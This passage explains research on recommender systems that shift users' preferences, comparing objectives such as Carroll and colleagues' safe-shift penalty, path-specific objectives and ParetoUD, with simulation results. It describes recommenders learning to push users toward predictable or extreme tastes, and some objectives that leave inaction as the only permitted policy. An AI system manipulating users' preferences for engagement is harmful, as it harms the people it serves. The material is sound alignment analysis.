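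The forecasts depend on the choice rule and on varied data. In the researchers' tests, a wrong rule predicted choices less accurately, so a company could compare rules by their accuracy without observing anyone's preferences. Varied data may be harder to get. Half of the simulated logs came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, close to the condition the network later had to predict. Logs from a feed that always optimized for engagement would contain much less evidence of how users respond to such a mix.

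### Turning the comparison into a penalty

Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that the designer is prepared to trust "safe shifts". One option is to trust no change and use the user's initial preferences as the baseline. Another is to trust the changes that would occur under a random feed, which they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally, "natural" would describe a user who knew all the available content and had full control over how her preferences changed. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the random feed is a rough substitute that at least removes the recommender's own choices.

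The penalty compares what each chosen item x is worth to the user as she is, u, with what it would be worth to her under the safe shifts:

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

The user who started at (0.8, 0.6) for comedy and news moved to about (0.95, 0.32) after two comedy clips. A third comedy clip is worth 0.95 to her now and 0.80 to her initial self, which adds 0.15 to D. A clip at (0.28, 0.96), mostly news, is worth about 0.57 to her now and 0.80 to her initial self, which subtracts 0.23. The researchers call D a distance, but it can be negative, and a system can lower it by showing clips that her initial self would have liked more than she does now.

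Subtracting both penalties from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value to her present self + ν₁ × value to her initial self + ν₂ × value to her random-feed self

The system therefore maximises a weighted average of three evaluations. The researchers gave them equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

Natural Bob would be safe under this objective if both baselines leave him as he is. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, each further step of conspiracies earns 100 points from his present self and −100 from each of the other two, for an average of about −33. Leaving him alone earns 10. The negative scores from his other selves recur at every step, so they keep their effect over a long horizon, unlike a one-off penalty for changing him. With Bob's numbers, the protection holds at every horizon if ν₁ and ν₂ add up to at least 0.45. Like real-time reward, the calculation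 assumes that scores from his different selves are on a common scale.

Using initial preferences as the only baseline would come close to Dean and Morgenstern's goal for their recommender, which is to keep the user's taste where it started. Under their conditions, the total loss of agreement with the starting taste grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total after a million steps would be about twice the total after a thousand. But this goal gives the system an incentive to undo any change, including one from a friend's advice or the user's own reflection. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, and add the random-feed baseline partly for that reason.

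### What the penalty achieved in simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to her is the cosine of the angle between the item and her taste. Users start with tastes around 130° and drift towards tastes they expect the coming feed to satisfy. Their choices are most predictable when their taste is near 270° and somewhat predictable near 80°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those tastes.

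The researchers trained recommenders with and without the penalty, using either a one-step or a long horizon. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

| Scored by | One-step, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | One-step, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
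| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users towards 270°. An item at 270° scores 1 point with a user whose taste is also at 270°, but about −0.77 with the same user when their taste is at 130°. The feed users ended up with scored slightly below zero by their initial preferences. The one-step system moved users in the same direction, but less strongly.

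With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to both baselines. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weak evidence that the system served users better, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The increase does show that training worked and that, in this simulation, a feed could be acceptable to all three versions of the user. A measure of welfare that was not part of the training would provide a stronger test.

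Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, enough for a company paid by engagement to notice. The penalised feed also suited users' initial tastes better than the tastes they had while using it (6.21 versus 5.28), which looks like a mild form of lock-in.

Those systems trained on the simulated users directly. A company would have to train on its own network's forecasts, so the researchers tried that too. The penalised system still did well, with a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. In this test, it ranked the two correctly but was least accurate for the unpenalised system, where a warning mattered most, giving it more than twice its true score. It also estimated the unpenalised feed's value at 1.48 by users' random-feed preferences, when the true value was −1.83.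 Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, which would not be possible in every real setting.

### Random feeds also change people

The random feed moved the simulated users too, mostly towards 80°. The rule that produced this drift also let the other recommenders move users to 270°, so calling the drift natural makes it sound more harmless than it may be. A user who saw no feed might have stayed at 130°, but the simulation couldn't represent that case because its users had to pick something from every list.

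Other models give more reason for caution about using a random feed as the baseline. In Jiang and colleagues' model, random recommendations slowly drove interests to extremes. In Hązła and colleagues' model, users split into two camps, and Dean and Morgenstern point out that this split is almost certain in the long run even if the shared content is chosen at random. If real users behaved like that, polarisation would count as safe under that baseline, and a recommender could be penalised for preventing it.

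A random selection also reflects what people have uploaded. If most of a site's political posts are angry, most of the political posts in its random feed will be too. A chronological feed is another possible baseline, but it depends on which accounts a user follows, and X's algorithm also changed which accounts users followed.

Carroll and colleagues partly address this problem by using several baselines and flagging large departures for further investigation. They accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. Forecasts of preference shifts could still be useful without the penalty. If one candidate feed would concentrate users' tastes and another would not, the company should be able to explain the difference before it releases the first.

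### Removing the reward for influence

A designer can withhold any reward a system would get from changing users' preferences, instead of penalising the changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides a system's environment into delicate and robust parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs may be. The system may pursue rewards that depend on the delicate part, but its training gives it no credit for changing that part.

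Suppose the system is considering an action a. Let π be the policy it expects to follow afterwards, and let Z_ā be the course that the user's preferences would take after some default action ā. The path-specific objective scores the action as:

U(a, π, Z_ā)

The calculation includes the recommendation's direct effects but uses the preferences the user would have had under the default. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the recommendation to the reward that passes through her preferences.

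Holding the user's preferences fixed in the calculation would have stopped the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned. In the earlier illustration, first showing a left-wing user four right-wing articles raised the session's total from 12 clicks to about 20. With her preferences held fixed, the four articles get 0.4 clicks and the other 26 get 10.4. The total of 10.8 is less than the 12 clicks the recommender gets without provoking her.

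Farquhar and colleagues prefer to estimate Z_ā by simulating a trustworthy default policy, but they also consider assuming a simple rule for how preferences evolve, or holding them at a recorded value. Ordinary experiments can supply the estimate only for effects over a single step. For longer effects, a company would need to observe a user who had lived with the new feed but whose preferences had developed as if she hadn't. This is impossible, so the company has to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. These estimates may be inaccurate, but they still remove the incentive to change her preferences, as long as they don't depend on the action being scored.

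This differs from forbidding change. Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the calculation holds the person's position fixed, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

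A feed built like this could adapt to a user's new preferences if she changed her mind for her own reasons, but it would also do so if it had changed them itself by accident. In the example, an agent that sometimes acts at random may push the person in by mistake and then deliberately take the short path. If the baseline restarts from the user's current preferences at every decision, each accidental change becomes part of the next baseline.

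### Side effects that remain

A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. If the left-wing user's favourite articles also harden her views, the system would still show them, because they would earn the most clicks even if her views stayed the same. Derek's assistant has a similar problem. If the calculation keeps his ambition fixed, making him a poet scores well, and the misery that follows is left out of the score.

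Farquhar and colleagues observed the problem in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. They changed the score used to choose which systems to copy, so that it treated interests as delicate but left the system free to build users' loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and a random default policy did slightly better than the others. Interests still drifted because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

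The same tests help explain why context swapping had failed there. Rotating systems between environments slowed their learning at first, so users' interests changed less. Later it made the systems more accurate, so they showed users the same topics more often, which caused more drift.

Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because many influences already push them in different directions. They note that stability is an empirical question, a matter of degree, and hard to prove. The X experiment gives mixed support for this stability, since the algorithm's effect on opinions was small but apparently lasting.

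This approach is closer to a penalty than it seems. *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023), a set of slides, lists the recommender method of Carroll and colleagues both as an impact measure, which penalises side effects, and as a path-specific objective. The method fits both descriptions because the user's present evaluation drops out of its formula when ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, so the system then gains nothing by making her easier to please.

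### Scoring by the person she would have become

In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and Bob, Carroll and colleagues state a general version of this idea, called natural-shifts reward:

max E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)]

The objective scores each step by averaging over the evaluative states the user could have been in by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a football fan would have a 30% chance of losing interest by the end of the year if the system did nothing. The score for a match shown then depends 70% on how she would value it as a fan and 30% on how she would value it after losing interest. The objective as written keeps these weights even if the company learns whether she has lost interest.

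Natural-shifts reward avoids the lock-in that initial reward causes. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, and would return to his natural state after one step of inaction. Under initial reward, the best policy keeps him a conspiracy theorist and earns 300 points over three steps. Natural-shifts reward uses his evaluation as a conspiracy theorist only for the first step, so the best policy shows him conspiracies once and then stops. This earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 points and delays his recovery by one step.

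But the natural course may not be a good one. Charlie, the therapy user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, might have come to question them on his own after a few months. A chatbot trained on natural-shifts reward would encourage those patterns until about then. It would earn nothing extra for helping him question them sooner, because the reward is based on the preferences he would have had at each point if the chatbot had done nothing. The objective can also reward influence. Derek would still want to be a poet if nobody helped him, so the objective rewards the assistant for making him one.

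### When only inaction passes

Carroll and colleagues propose two stricter objectives. Constrained real-time reward lets the system maximise the user's evaluation at each step, but only with policies that do not influence her:

max E[Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The two distributions have to be identical, so an action that raised the football fan's chance of losing interest from 30% to 30.1% would break the rule. Because an evaluative state includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, answering a question can break it too. If Alice's assistant passes on her doctor's good news, Alice will judge fast food differently afterwards. The assistant could find a cheaper shop for the groceries she always buys without breaking the rule, provided that saving money doesn't change how she evaluates anything else. In most of the researchers' examples, inaction is the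 only optimal policy under this objective.

The rule would be more practical if it allowed small differences, as Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence condition does. The designer would then have to choose a distance measure and a tolerance, and a large tolerance could permit a harmful change as long as it was gradual.

ParetoUD permits influence if every version of the user accepts the result. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of R_θ under policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if:

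EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

A policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user and at least as good for all the others. As in Bernheim and Rangel's relation, each version compares options only on its own scale.

Suppose a language app could offer no lessons, or one a month, one a week or one a day. The learner's present self and the Spanish speaker she could become score the plans differently:

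| Plan | Present self | Future Spanish speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly | 1 | 2 |
| Weekly | 3 | 4 |
| Daily | 2 | 9 |

All three lesson plans pass the first test. Weekly lessons are better than monthly ones for both selves, so monthly lessons are ruled out. ParetoUD permits either of the remaining plans, weekly or daily. If the learner gave daily lessons −1, only the weekly plan would be left.

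One objection blocks a policy. Natural Bob scores three steps of inaction at 30 points. Including one step of conspiracies would lower the score to −80, so he rejects every policy with such a step, which leaves only inaction.

That protects Bob, but the rule gives a veto to every version of the user that some policy could produce. Suppose the language app could also humiliate the learner until she hated Spanish and gave every lesson −5. That version of her could veto every lesson plan, even if the app never humiliated anyone. The more ways a system has to change people, the more potential objectors it has to satisfy. Adding an idealised, well-informed version of the user would make the test even stricter, because every version must agree.

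### Teaching and therapy

The baselines work least well for products whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly for their beneficial influence. Constrained real-time reward would rule out a Spanish lesson if it changed how the learner judged Spanish films. Natural-shifts reward would score the lesson only by its worth to someone who never learned the language.

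ParetoUD does better when people want to change and are glad afterwards. It fails when the condition they want help with makes them reject the help. Diana has the same scores as Bob, so her tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise, and her trainer can do nothing. On a bad day, someone with depression might likewise rather be left alone than hear a suggestion to call a friend. The objective would let her judgement that day veto her whole treatment.

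A designer could compare the system with a good human practitioner instead. Farquhar and colleagues require only that the default policy be trustworthy, so a therapy chatbot's baseline could be the changes that patients usually go through with a competent therapist. This would allow ordinary therapeutic progress while flagging a growing dependence on the chatbot. But somebody would have to decide which therapists are competent and which of their effects are good, and baselines were supposed to avoid that decision. A single baseline of this kind would also work only for a narrow product, because a general assistant may act as a tutor, a shopping aid and a confidant, and each role would need its own baseline.

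Carroll and colleagues conclude from the strictness of ParetoUD that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers may need to reconsider whether to build it. That is reasonable advice for a feed that would turn people into conspiracy theorists, but it would also discourage building a personal trainer that most users would later be grateful for.

### The eight objectives compared

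Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious for many uses. They argue that designers must choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which can favour inaction, and making contested judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their evidence consists of small constructed cases. One case is enough to show that an objective can fail, but it is little evidence of how often the objective would fail in a real product.

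| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Verdict of Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Likely to reward influence, often of a highly undesirable kind |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Gives the system a free hand to influence her |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Likely to cause lock-in; can still reward influence and leave her very unhappy |
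| Natural-shifts reward | The user as she would have been under inaction | Gives up on improving on her natural course; can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with no influence allowed | Gives up on improving on her natural course; may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user at the current step, ignoring later ones | Can still reward influence; makes systems less capable; hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic |
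| Privileged reward | One evaluative state chosen by the designer | Requires a value judgement; can still lead the user away from the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable evaluative state, each with a veto | May be too restrictive; sometimes only inaction passes |
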